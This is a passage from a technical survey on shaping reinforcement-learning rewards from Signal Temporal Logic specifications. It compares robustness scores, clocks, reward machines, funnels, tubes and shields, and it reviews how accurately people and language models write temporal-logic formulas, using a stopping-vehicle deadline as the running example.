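Hamilton tested the effect on the cart and pole. The pole had to stay within 12°, or 0.21 radians, and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. If STLGym scores the two requirements separately and adds them, a perfect step earns 2.61 points. An agent that ignores the pole loses at most 0.21 points, and Hamilton found that agents often did. Weights of 4.77 for the pole and 0.417 for the cart make each requirement worth about 1 point.

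Agents learned faster with these weights than without them, but they learned fastest from a single formula that took the minimum. So shadowing did not slow learning here, although the test was weak because it used only two requirements on a simple task.

### Revised scores

Several researchers have replaced the minimum with a formula that takes all the requirements into account. Singh and Saha, who first proposed theirs in 2023, combine n scores as

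(sum of the scores − δ × erf(0.3δ)) / n

where δ is the gap between the largest and smallest scores, and erf is a function that rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. The result is the average score minus a penalty for imbalance. They use a smoothed version of δ and treat "always" and "eventually" in the same way, averaging over time.

This gives up the rule that a negative score means failure. Singh and Saha consider a smooth combined score important for stable learning, but smoothness makes some such sacrifice unavoidable. If a smooth score treats two requirements equally, and equals their common value whenever both have the same score, it must behave like a plain average close to zero. The average of 0.02 and −0.01 is positive, even though a run with those scores fails the second requirement.

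Singh and Saha argue that the sign doesn't matter for a reward, because an agent can learn good behaviour from negative numbers just as well. That is true, but the order of runs does matter, and the revised score can get it wrong. Consider two runs of the stopping vehicle, applying the new formula only to the "and":

- Braking at 1.9 m/s² leaves the vehicle moving at 0.5 m/s after 5 seconds. Its three scores are −0.4, 3.75 and 1.1, and the revised score is about 0.21.
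- Coasting for about 1.27 seconds and then braking at 2.9 m/s² stops it on time, 0.1 m before the line. All three scores are 0.1, so the revised score is also 0.1.

The run that misses the deadline ranks above the one that meets every requirement, because its large distance from the line makes up for being late.

Agents trained on the revised score nevertheless did well in experiments. Singh and Saha trained six simulated robots with formulas such as "reach a forward speed of 0.5 within 15 steps, and stay upright". The table compares the ordinary minimum with the revised score. The robustness columns show the average score under the ordinary rules, whichever reward the agent trained on.

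| Robot | Distance, minimum | Distance, revised | Robustness, minimum | Robustness, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 308 | 542 | 7.30 | 12.04 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

All six robots travelled further with the revised score than with the minimum or three other alternatives to it. But only the half-cheetah, whose formula contains just a speed requirement, met its formula by a noticeably larger margin, and the walker's margin was smaller. The formulas require only a modest speed. Once a robot reaches it, the minimum usually depends on another requirement, so going faster doesn't increase the reward. With the revised score, going faster still does.

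That helps if the designer wants a fast robot and set a low threshold only to get training started. But for the stopping vehicle, the same property would reward every extra metre left before the line and so encourage harder braking than necessary.

The swimmer agent trained on the minimum drifted backwards, even though its average robustness was positive. The swimmer's formula required forward speed at only one moment in each window, so occasional brief forward strokes were probably enough to satisfy it.

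The distances are less certain than they look. Singh and Saha tested the trained controllers from 100 different starts, but they don't report how much the results vary between training runs. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the half-cheetah's distance as 416 rather than 542 after the same amount of training, which would put it behind one of the alternatives.

The thresholds also need tuning. The hopper covered 15.9 units when its formula required forward movement of at least 0.1, and 20.7 when it required 0.5. With a threshold of 1 or 2, the hopper fell over in every test.

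### Storing a window of past states

Even with a better way to combine requirements, the agent can't tell how much time it has left. Jones and colleagues solved this by combining the last few states into one larger state, an approach that Aksaray and colleagues developed further in 2016. This window of states has to be as long as the timed part inside the outer "always" or "eventually", such as the F[0,5] in G[0,60](signal → F[0,5](v ≤ 0.1)). With a step every 0.1 seconds, the window contains 51 states, counting both ends. Each window contains enough information to check the inner formula, so a reward based on the window is Markov.

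The number of possible windows grows very quickly with their length. If a designer divides distance and speed into 300 cells, and the vehicle can move to any of three cells at each step, there are 300 × 3⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁶, possible windows of 51 states. Jones and colleagues used windows of about four steps, which a table can handle. A neural network could take the distance, speed and signal reading from each of the 51 states as 153 input numbers, but it would still have to learn that the time the signal appeared matters most. Allowing for delays, as Wang and colleagues do, lengthens the window to 61 states for a tolerance of 1 second.

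A window also doesn't remove the mismatch between a sum and a maximum. The score for "eventually" is the largest value in the run, while the return adds up the values at every step. According to Wang and colleagues, Aksaray and colleagues bridged the gap with an approximation:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The part inside the logarithm is a sum, so the designer can give a reward of e^(βx) at each step. The error is at most (log n)/β. For the 50 steps of the stopping run with β = 1, the error can reach 3.9, which is far too much when a successful stop scores 0.1. Setting β to 100 reduces the maximum error to 0.04. But the reward for a step at rest is then about 500 million times the reward for a step at 0.2 m/s, so the reward is effectively sparse again.

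Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2019), in *Structured Reward Functions using STL*, also keep recent states in a buffer, but use them to reward earlier steps. Once the buffer is full, they reward each step according to the score of the stretch from that step to the end of the buffer. The agent therefore gets a local reward that reflects what happened next, instead of one number for the whole run. In their test on the cart and pole, agents trained this way balanced the pole for longer than agents trained with the usual reward of 1 per step.

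The designer has to choose the length of the buffer, and a short one would distort how a deadline is scored. With a 2-second buffer, a vehicle that has 3 seconds left to stop would get a negative score for still moving. Even in a longer buffer, the last few steps are scored with very little data about what happens after them.

STLGym records the history to calculate the reward, but the agent observes only the current state. Hamilton included one timed formula in his experiments, which required the pendulum to stay upright for 10 steps, or half a second, at some point in the run. The example agents did this, then let the pendulum fall and swung it up again, and some held it up for longer than others. The reward probably explains this behaviour, because it depends on the best half-second so far. That can't get worse, so an agent that has succeeded once loses no reward by letting the pendulum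 fall.

This test involves a duration but not a deadline, because the half-second can come at any time. The formulas that Singh and Saha used set time limits of 5 to 15 steps, but a robot that moves forward steadily meets them without having to know how much time is left. Neither experiment shows that an agent can learn from a robustness score to hurry when it is running late.

### Planning with a learned model

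An agent that can predict the results of its actions can score whole predicted sequences, so it doesn't need a separate reward for each step. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) try this in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They first let a simulated system act at random and train a neural network to predict its next state. At every step, a search program proposes many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one with the highest robustness score. The controller carries out only the first action and plans again.

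In a cruise control task, a car had to settle between 15 and 50 units behind another car that sped up and slowed down erratically. Its score averaged 7.7 over 30 runs, and the highest possible score was 17.5. A simulated robot arm reached its target in every run. The controllers also did well on the simulators' usual rewards, which Kapoor and colleagues had not used for training.

But their formulas have no time limits, and most of their controllers plan only 2 to 10 steps ahead. To plan the whole five-second stop, the vehicle's controller would have to predict 50 steps. They did plan 50 steps ahead in one task, driving a car out of a valley, but this took about 100,000 predictions for every action. The vehicle's controller would also have to remember when the signal appeared.

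## How do clocks and moving boundaries make deadlines learnable?

Rewarding the vehicle for being on time requires only one fact about the past, which is how long ago the signal appeared. A window of 51 past states includes this fact but also much irrelevant information, so some methods instead add clocks, which record only elapsed time, to the state. Others give the agent the time and a boundary that moves as time passes.

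### A countdown for the stopping vehicle

The simplest clock is a countdown that jumps to 50 when the signal appears and falls by one at every step of 0.1 seconds. If the vehicle stops in time, the countdown changes to "no signal pending". If time runs out while the vehicle is still moving, the countdown changes to "missed". The countdown therefore has 53 values, the whole numbers from 50 to 0 and the two labels. With the 300 cells for distance and speed used earlier, this makes 300 × 53 = 15,900 states. By comparison, if the vehicle can move to any of three cells at each step, there are 300 × 3⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁶, possible windows.

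Now that the state includes the countdown, a reward of 1 for stopping while the countdown is running is Markov. At 2 m/s and 6 m from the line, the punctual vehicle has a countdown of 10 and the late one has the label "missed", so the same last second of braking can earn 1 point in one run and nothing in the other. The policy can also depend on the countdown, so the vehicle can learn to brake harder when a slippery patch has delayed it.

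The countdown also makes it easier to specify a gentle stop. Without a clock, penalising both time and hard braking taught the vehicle a single braking rate for all speeds. Suppose the designer instead gives 1 point for a punctual stop and subtracts 0.01a² per second of braking at rate a, with γ = 1. The punctual stop with the smallest penalty from speed v brakes at v/5 throughout and loses 0.002v² points. From 10 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² earns 0.8 in total and braking at 5 m/s² earns 0.5. From 15 m/s the best rate is 3 m/s², and from 5 m/s it is 1 m/s². The exact penalty weight matters little as long as the total penalty for a punctual stop stays below the 1-point reward, which here holds up to about 22 m/s.

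With γ below 1, an earlier stop still earns a larger discounted reward. The designer can avoid this by letting the countdown continue after the vehicle stops and giving the point when the countdown reaches 0, so every on-time stop is discounted equally.

*Optimal by Design* (Elrakaiby, Spoletini and Nuseibeh, 2020) generates such countdowns from written requirements. In its example, a robot waiter earns a reward of 100 if it reaches a table within 4 time units of a customer asking to order. The requirement is inactive until the customer asks, which starts a countdown from 4. The designer can also name a condition that cancels it. The paper's software computes the best policy from a complete model of the restaurant, but an agent that learns by trial and error could use the same states.

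### When several deadlines run at once

Each requirement needs its own countdown, and the numbers of possible values multiply. The waiter's countdown has five values, counting "inactive", so four tables have 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Two independent five-second deadlines for the vehicle have 53² = 2,809 combinations, and three have almost 149,000. Elrakaiby and colleagues report that their prototype can handle thousands of states but that this growth is still a problem for it.

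A single requirement can also have several deadlines running. Suppose a second signal appears while the vehicle is still braking for the first. How much the state has to record depends on the requirement:

- If the vehicle must come to rest within 5 seconds of each signal, one stop settles both, so the earlier deadline is enough.
- If it must stay at rest for 5 seconds after each signal, only the latest signal matters.
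- If it must sound its horn exactly 5 seconds after each signal, every signal in the last 5 seconds matters. Each of the 50 steps may or may not have had one, which gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possibilities.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) covers cases where one number can replace the window of past states for each timed part of the formula. That number is a counter called a flag. For "eventually", the flag jumps to its highest value when the condition holds and then falls step by step. For "always", the flag rises while the condition holds and drops to zero when it doesn't.

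In one example, a robot must visit regions A and B every 3 minutes. With one step per minute, each flag has four values. On a map of 36 cells, this gives 36 × 4 × 4 = 576 states, compared with up to 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, windows of four positions. The method covers formulas with an outer "always" or "eventually" and one layer of timed conditions inside.

The flags save memory, but the reward that Venkataraman and colleagues combine with them doesn't quite match the requirement. For a condition that must always hold, the reward is close to −1 on every step where the recent past violates the condition, and close to 0 otherwise. Training therefore favors a policy that violates the condition on one step in every run over a policy that violates it on eight steps in half its runs and never in the others, although the first policy never meets the requirement. They give a bound on how much this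 reward can reduce the chance of success, but the example seems to contradict it.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes a version with one more flag, which equals 1 at the end of a run exactly when the whole run has met the formula, so a designer can reward the agent directly for meeting it.

### Reward machines with clocks

A reward machine is a finite-state automaton that tracks which events have happened and gives rewards based on them. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must pick up a key and then open a door. A machine for this task needs only three states: no key, key in hand, and door open. A program detects the events and moves the machine from state to state, and the designer sets a reward for each move. Because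 the agent observes the machine's state as well as its surroundings, the reward is Markov even though it depends on history.

The vehicle's countdown is a reward machine with 53 states, and a deadline of 8 seconds would need 83. The timed reward machines of Roy and colleagues replace the numbered states with clocks. A move between machine states can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks, and can reset a clock to zero. With a clock x that counts steps, the stopping requirement needs only three machine states:

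| Machine state | Event and guard | Next state | Reset | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Signal appears | Pending | x = 0 | 0 |
| Pending | Vehicle at rest, x ≤ 50 | Waiting | none | 1 |
| Pending | x > 50 | Missed | none | 0 |

The agent still has to learn what to do at each clock reading, so this shortens the description rather than the learning problem.

Roy and colleagues use two clocks for a taxi in slow traffic. The guard x > 1 gives the taxi a higher reward for taking longer over each move, and the guard y ≤ 14 sets a deadline for picking up the passenger. Every action takes one time unit, and the agent can choose to wait before it acts. The designer can also penalize waiting in particular states.

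If clocks show only whole numbers, all readings above the largest number in any guard have the same effect. The number of combined states is therefore finite, and Q-learning converges to the best policy under the usual conditions.

If time is continuous, there may be no best policy. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, an agent earns rewards of 5 and then 7 if it first waits for more than 0 but less than 1 time unit. If it waits exactly 0 or 1, it gets −10 in place of one of those rewards. For γ = 0.9, a wait of 0.1 has a return of 11.13, and shorter waits bring the return closer to 11.3 without reaching it. An agent limited to whole-number waits gets −3.7 or −4.1 for the same actions.

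Smaller time steps would help, but they quickly increase the number of states. Roy and colleagues instead restrict the agent to waits that bring its clocks very close to whole numbers, and prove that the return is close to the best possible if the discount factor is high enough. The table gives the sizes of two taxi tasks in an environment with 500 states before the machine is added.

| Taxi task | Time | Combined states | States visited | Training time |
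|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whole numbers | 51,000 | 1,050 | 184 s |
| A | Continuous | 1,402,500 | 3,148 | 356 s |
| B | Whole numbers | 127,500 | 910 | 50 s |
| B | Continuous | 23,358,000 | 2,990 | 84 s |

Multiplying the states by 53 need not make learning 53 times slower. The agents visited few of the combined states, mostly because the others can't occur. A designer can also use one braking step to update the agent's estimates for many countdown readings, because the vehicle moves the same way whatever the reading. Roy and colleagues did this for readings close to the actual one, and returns rose significantly in both environments they tested.

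Even with a clock, an agent can struggle to learn from a sparse reward. In another test, the taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and reach the destination within 15 more. The agent learned the task reliably when it was rewarded for completing each stage, but not when it received a single reward at the end. A potential that depends on the machine's state could provide similar guidance without changing the optimal policies.

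Gómez Ruiz and colleagues leave the timing to a separate program. It checks short STL formulas during the run, and the results serve as events for ordinary reward machines. They recommend short formulas because the running score of a long one gives little information until the end. Several machines can run in parallel, but the designer has to combine their rewards in a weighted sum and so must again choose weights.

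### Building the machine from a formula

A designer who writes a timed machine by hand has to get every guard and reset right. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) build the machine from an STL formula instead.

For "whenever the signal appears, stop within 5 seconds", the automaton monitors for signals and splits into two copies when one appears. One copy keeps monitoring, and the other starts a clock and checks whether the vehicle stops in time. Both copies must succeed. Each new signal starts another clock, so the memory is a list of running clocks and the event required for each. A long enough list can handle even the requirement to sound the horn exactly 5 seconds after each signal.

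The copies share a total weight of 1, and a copy's weight is divided equally when it splits. On each step, the reward is a small number r multiplied by the total weight of the copies in an accepting state. A copy watching for signals is accepting. A copy waiting for the vehicle to stop becomes accepting when the vehicle stops, but if the deadline passes first, it never becomes accepting.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, meets the formula with probability 1. But a return of exactly 1 requires the full reward on every step, so no copy may ever be waiting. Suppose γ = 0.99, r = 0.01 and a single signal appears at the start of a run that never ends. Half the weight then earns nothing until the vehicle stops:

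| Outcome | Return |
|---|---|
| Stops after 2 seconds | 0.91 |
| Stops after 5 seconds | 0.80 |
| Misses the deadline | 0.50 |

The guarantee doesn't apply to either of the stops that meet the deadline. The reward ranks both above missing the deadline, but it ranks the harsher stop higher. Bozkurt and colleagues' theory uses weaker discounting in non-accepting states, which would reduce this pressure to hurry, but their experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout.

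They tested the method on five simulated systems: a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each, a position x had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version added a deadline. After visiting either outer region, the system had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps.

The competing agents received the robustness score at every step and had a general-purpose memory. Some observed the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and another used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. All agents trained with PPO for 400,000 steps, with five runs per method.

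Without the deadline, agents with the reward machine quickly learned to meet the formula in every test run. They had higher success rates than the competing agents on every system except one robot arm, where the competing agents were close. With the deadline, the competing agents did much worse, while the agents with the reward machine still met the formula in all or nearly all runs. On that one robot arm, the deadline improved their results, perhaps because returning to the middle brought the arm closer to its next target.

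A list of 500 positions covers an entire run, so the agents that had it had enough information. They may have struggled to extract the timing from so many numbers, or the robustness score may have been a poor reward. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the memory and the reward changed together.

It also lacks an obvious comparison with a single countdown, which would have been enough memory for this task because one visit to the middle meets every pending deadline. The list of clocks should be most useful for formulas that need more than one countdown. Its length matters there because once the list is full, the method treats any further obligation as a failure. In the experiments, the list had room for 50 entries.

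### Choosing the times in advance

The word "eventually" leaves the exact time open, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is making progress. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) sets specific times before each run. If a robot has to visit regions A and B within 160 steps, it might schedule A for step 35 and B for step 120. The state then needs only the current step, the next goal and a few flags, and the agent can receive a dense reward for getting closer to that goal.

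A bad schedule may be impossible to keep, so the method tries many schedules during training and increasingly favours those the agent estimates to have high value. Before a test run, it picks the most promising one. On five simulated systems, including a four-legged robot, the method's success rate was on average 31.6% higher than that of the best competing method.

The method excludes formulas that contain "or" and formulas in which something must always eventually happen, such as the requirement to stop within 5 seconds of every signal. If signals appear unpredictably, nobody can schedule the stops before the run begins.

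### Funnels

A designer can go further and specify what is acceptable at every moment. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a funnel, a limit that starts loose and tightens over time. Their reward is

score of the current state + w(t) − highest possible score

where w(t) is the width of the funnel and shrinks exponentially. For the stopping vehicle, the score of the current state is 0.1 − v and the highest possible score is 0.1, so the reward is simply w(t) − v. The width acts as a falling speed limit, and the reward is positive when the vehicle is below it.

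The exponential limit falls too fast at first for this vehicle. If it falls from 10 m/s to 0.1 m/s in 5 seconds and eventually levels off at 0.05 m/s, it drops to 3.5 m/s in the first second. To keep up, the vehicle would have to brake at an average of 6.5 m/s² during that second, but it can brake at only 5 m/s².

A more basic problem is that w(t) depends only on time, so if all runs last equally long, it adds the same total to each and can't change which policy is best. That leaves −v, the familiar speed penalty that encourages harsh braking. The funnel can affect the best policy when two requirements apply at once, because the reward is then the smaller of two funnel rewards.

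Saxena and colleagues nevertheless found that the funnel helped. A simulated wheeled robot had to stay in one circle from step 900 to 1,300 and in another from step 1,600 to 2,000. It succeeded with the funnel but not with the plain score. If the runs were equally long, the funnel must have made the task easier to learn without changing the best policy. The paper shows only one path for each reward, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

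They also compared the funnel with flags on a task where the robot had to stay within 1 unit of a point. After almost the same training time, both robots met the requirement, but the smallest margin during the run was 0.938 with the funnel and 0.102 with flags. The funnel's reward rises as the robot gets closer to the centre, while the flags' reward depends only on whether the robot is inside.

### Spatiotemporal tubes

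A tube has limits on both sides. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give each measured quantity a lower limit l(t) and an upper limit u(t) that change over time. A separate program chooses the limits before training so that any run that stays inside them throughout meets the formula. The agent observes the time, and for each quantity x it receives

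k × min(x − l(t), u(t) − x)

where k is a weight. This is positive inside the tube, negative outside it, and highest in the middle. The agent's reward is the sum over all quantities.

For the stopping vehicle, the middle of the tube could follow the gentle stop, at a speed of 10 − 2t, with the limits narrowing from 1 m/s to 0.1 m/s on either side. With k = 1 and γ = 1, braking at 2 m/s² earns about 27 points over the 50 steps, while braking at 5 m/s² earns about −123. A tube can discourage rushing because it penalises speeds that are too low as well as too high. But the formula didn't specify how to stop, so the preference for gentle braking comes from the person or program that drew the tube.

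Jagabathula and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems:

| System | Length of task | Time to build the tube | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 35 s | about 1 minute | about 1 hour |
| Cart and pole | 20 s | about 25 seconds | about 15 minutes |
| Spacecraft | 15 s | 0.91 seconds | about 15 minutes |

For the spacecraft, an existing method gives a formula for the controller and requires no training, but that controller exceeded the spacecraft's limit on control effort. The learned controller can't exceed the limit because its network only outputs permitted values.

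The cart had to swing its pole upright within 5 seconds and keep it within 15° of vertical from then on. It also had to be between positions 4 and 5 from 10 to 12 seconds, and between −4 and −3 from 18 to 20 seconds. During the 10-to-12-second window, the cart briefly left its tube. This voids the guarantee but doesn't necessarily violate the formula, since a tube can be narrower than the formula requires.

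Jagabathula and colleagues present the recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail completely when they reach a boundary. But they acknowledge that even a brief exit could cause a collision in a safety-critical system.

Such exits are unsurprising given the form of the reward. For each quantity, the reward is k times the difference between half the tube's width and the distance from the middle. The width depends only on the time, so, as with the funnel, it doesn't affect the best policy when runs are equally long. The agent learns to stay near the middle, but there is no extra penalty for crossing the edge. If the edge is 0.5 from the middle, moving from the edge to 0.6 away lowers the reward by only 0.1k. Because the rewards are added up, a well-balanced pole can also compensate for a cart that is outside its range.

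### A boundary the agent cannot cross

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce moving boundaries throughout training instead of putting them in the reward. Their program calculates the slack, which is the time left minus the time the robot would need in the worst case.

Suppose a robot has 10 seconds to reach a charger 12 m away. It can move at 2 m/s, but wind may slow it by 0.5 m/s, so it needs up to 8 seconds and has 2 seconds of slack. If the charger can move away at 0.2 m/s, the distance could grow to 14 m by the deadline. The robot would then need up to 9.3 seconds, leaving 0.7 seconds of slack. While there is plenty of slack, the robot can explore freely. As it runs out, the program adjusts the robot's actions to keep the slack from becoming negative.

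The reward then doesn't have to include the deadline and can cover other goals, such as saving energy. But the designer has to know the robot's top speed and the largest possible disturbance. Yüksel and colleagues also assume the robot can move in any direction immediately, and leave a full treatment of more complicated movement to future work.

### Memory, formulas and guarantees

| Method | Added to the state | Formulas covered | Guarantee |
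|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | One counter per timed part | Two layers of timed conditions | A bound on the loss, which seems doubtful |
| Timed reward machine | Machine state and clocks | Whatever the designer builds | With whole-number time, learning converges to the best policy for the reward |
| STL reward machine | A list of clocks | All of STL, if the list is long enough | Meets the formula if the expected return is exactly 1 |
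| Scheduled goals | Time, next goal and flags | No "or" and no "always eventually" | None |
| Funnel | Time | Mostly one layer of timed conditions | None |
| Tube | Time | All of STL, according to its designers | Meets the formula if the run stays inside |
| Enforced boundary | Time left for each task | Up to two layers, including moving targets | Holds during training if the movement limits are right |

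Funnels and tubes need the least memory because the reward function already contains the timetable. This is a disadvantage when events are unpredictable. A tube drawn before the run can't depend on when the signal appears, so to meet the stopping requirement for every possible signal, it would have to make the vehicle stop at least once every 5 seconds, even without a signal. The designer could instead start a new tube at each signal, but the agent would then need a clock that resets, as in a timed reward machine.

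The guarantees for the learned policies do not rule out a missed deadline after ordinary, imperfect training. The convergence results assume unlimited experience, and the guarantee for tubes does not ensure that the agent will stay inside them. The enforced boundary does cover imperfect policies, but it relies on a separate program that uses information about how fast the robot can move.

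## Do formal specifications and language models reduce the need for expertise?

A designer who writes a formula and lets a program build the clocks or the tube no longer has to set a penalty for every requirement. But somebody still has to decide what to measure and check that the formula means what they intended, which people often get wrong. Language models can now do much of the writing, for both formulas and reward code, but in recent tests even the best models got roughly a fifth to a half of the formulas wrong.

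### What a formula leaves open

The stopping requirement took one line of STL, but turning that line into a trained controller takes several further decisions:

| Decision | Example for the stopping vehicle | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable condition | "At rest" becomes v ≤ 0.1 m/s | How accurate the speed sensor is |
| Threshold | Comfortable braking is at most 3 m/s² | What passengers tolerate |
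| Event | The countdown starts when the camera system recognises the signal | How long recognition takes |
| Scale | Speed in m/s or km/h | How the robustness score combines requirements |
| Tube | The speed should stay close to 10 − 2t | What a good stop looks like |
| Gains and settings | The tube's weight k, the discount factor | How the learning algorithm responds |

An engineer who knows the vehicle can choose the condition, the threshold and the event without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Scaling the score and setting the gains still take some knowledge of the training method.

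Events are easy to overlook. Suppose the camera system needs half a second to recognise the signal, and the countdown starts only then. A vehicle that brakes at 2 m/s² from that moment earns the full reward for a punctual stop, but it stops 5.5 seconds after the signal appeared. It travels 5 m before it starts braking and 25 m afterwards, so it stops at the line. The training results would not reveal the problem, because the score is correct for the signal as recorded.

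### How well do people read and write formulas?

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022) tested students and researchers on linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL that does not measure time in seconds. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad et al.) later tested more groups, including attendees of a specialist symposium. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

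| Group | Writing a formula from English | Explaining a formula in English |
|---|---|---|
| Students on a logic course | 47 | 23 |
| Researchers who had met the logic before | 28 | 15 |
| Students on a course devoted to a variant of the logic | 23 | 16 |
| Attendees of the symposium | 34 | 20 |
| Students who had only read a textbook | 66 | 48 |

The table does not show that the symposium attendees know less than students, because the groups answered different questions and the attendees had little time. But every group made more mistakes writing formulas, which a designer has to do, than reading them.

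In the earlier study, the most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out an "always" (G). If an engineer writes the stopping requirement as signal → F[0,5](v ≤ 0.1), without the outer G, the formula applies only to the first moment of the run. If the signal appears later, any behaviour satisfies the formula, so training on it gives the agent no incentive to stop.

Even a correctly written formula may allow behaviour that nobody wanted. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether an STL formula guaranteed that a team of robots would win a game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that it did, that it allowed losing plans, or that no plan could satisfy it. A reward designer faces much the same question, because the agent may learn any behaviour the formula allows.

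Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Someone who always answered that the formula guaranteed a win would have scored about 50%, because half of the formulas did. When a formula allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. The 13 people familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, though most participants preferred it.

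Most participants were new to formal logic and all were new to the game, so engineers checking their own system would probably do better. The tendency to approve is more worrying, because Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed Greenman's data.

### Requirements in structured English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, or FRET, lets engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English and generates the temporal logic for them. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe its five fields. The stopping requirement would look like this:

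| Field | Stopping requirement | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in driving mode | no |
| Condition | upon stop_signal | no |
| Component | Vehicle shall | yes |
| Timing | within 5 seconds | no |
| Response | satisfy speed <= 0.1 | yes |

The entries, read in order, form the sentence "in driving mode upon stop_signal Vehicle shall within 5 seconds satisfy speed <= 0.1". FRET adds the outer "always" automatically, which prevents the most common mistake in Greenman's tests. The line and the comfort limit each need their own sentence, such as "Vehicle shall always satisfy distance_to_line >= 0" for the line.

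The engineer still has to word the requirement carefully. If the engineer leaves out the timing, the formula only requires the vehicle to stop eventually. "Upon" starts a single deadline when the signal comes on, while "whenever" starts a new one at every moment the signal stays on. With "whenever", if the signal stays on for 20 seconds, the vehicle can never go more than 5 seconds without being at rest.

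Mismatched time units can also make a specification wrong. In one published example, FRET translated "within 30 seconds" into F[0,30], which is correct if each step lasts one second. The vehicle's controller makes ten decisions per second, so a limit of 5 steps would give it only half a second to stop.

FRET's formulas are for analysing and verifying systems. To train an agent, an engineer would still need something like the reward machines that Bozkurt and colleagues build from formulas.

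### A robot that helps people dress

The FRET example with the 30-second limit comes from *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), in which Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues formalised 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The requirements came from an analysis of what could go wrong, such as the robot losing track of the user. After the team split requirements that contained several obligations and removed duplicates, 117 distinct requirements remained.

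The work took ten weeks. Two researchers wrote the formal versions, and an expert on the dressing robot and an expert on FRET checked every one. The researchers also spent about ten hours discussing unclear requirements with the dressing expert. That is only about four minutes per requirement, but no tool could have supplied the answers. For example, one requirement was for corrective action "in a timely manner", and the expert's experience in the laboratory led to a limit of 30 seconds. Another was that the robot detect potential collisions "with a high level of accuracy", which became a probability of at least 0.9.

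That threshold would let the robot miss one potential collision in ten. Someone who knows nothing about temporal logic can see this and object, but would probably have accepted "a high level of accuracy" without comment. This seems to be an advantage of formal requirements, even for a team that later writes its reward by hand.

FRET can also check whether requirements conflict. Under one requirement, the robot had to confirm a command immediately if there was any ambiguity or risk. Under two others, it had to use several ways of communicating before confirming a command if speech was incomplete or background noise was too loud. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction but do not report whether it removed the conflict. Other checks ran out of time, and many of the remaining problems arose because the requirements didn't properly describe the robot's initial state.

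Formalising requirements can also add to their number. Farrell and colleagues started with 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller and ended up with 42 after talking to experts and studying test cases.

### Translating ordinary English

Early translators accepted only restricted English or fixed sentence patterns. Large language models are now the most common approach, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026), and they accept ordinary sentences.

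In *RESTL* (2026), Fang, Jin and colleagues trained a small language model to translate English into STL. On two test sets, it produced exactly the expected formula 68.4% and 59.9% of the time, compared with 55.9% and 45.4% for the best earlier method. A sample of 100 formulas contained 18 wrong numbers, 15 wrong operators, 14 cases of unnecessary content and 6 errors in the basic conditions. A model without their reinforcement learning made 39 operator errors. In one, it translated "remains less than 0.3" as "is less than 0.3 at some point", which is easy to miss when reading the formula.

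To train the translator, Fang and colleagues had to design a reward themselves. It was a weighted sum of four scores, for the conditions (0.2), the meaning (0.25), the length of the formula (0.35) and its overlap with the correct formula (0.2). Swapping "always" for "eventually" is a serious error, but it doesn't change the formula's length, so the formula can still get full marks for length, which has the largest weight.

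*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised accuracy on one of the same test sets to 81.4%. It also introduced a more realistic test in which most requirements involve some calculation, such as converting "within half an hour" to 1,800 seconds or 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. The model uses calculation tools for these steps, but people who checked 100 of its translations from English judged only 53% to be correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also scored 53%. Automatic matching had given Opus only 26%, because it rejects many formulas that have the right meaning in a different form.

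In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used a program that recognises equivalent formulas to check translations into linear temporal logic. They generated the formulas at random, so many were probably stranger than those an engineer would write.

| Test | Best model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| STL from fixed templates | ReasonSTL | 81% |
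| STL with units and arithmetic, judged by people | ReasonSTL and Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% |
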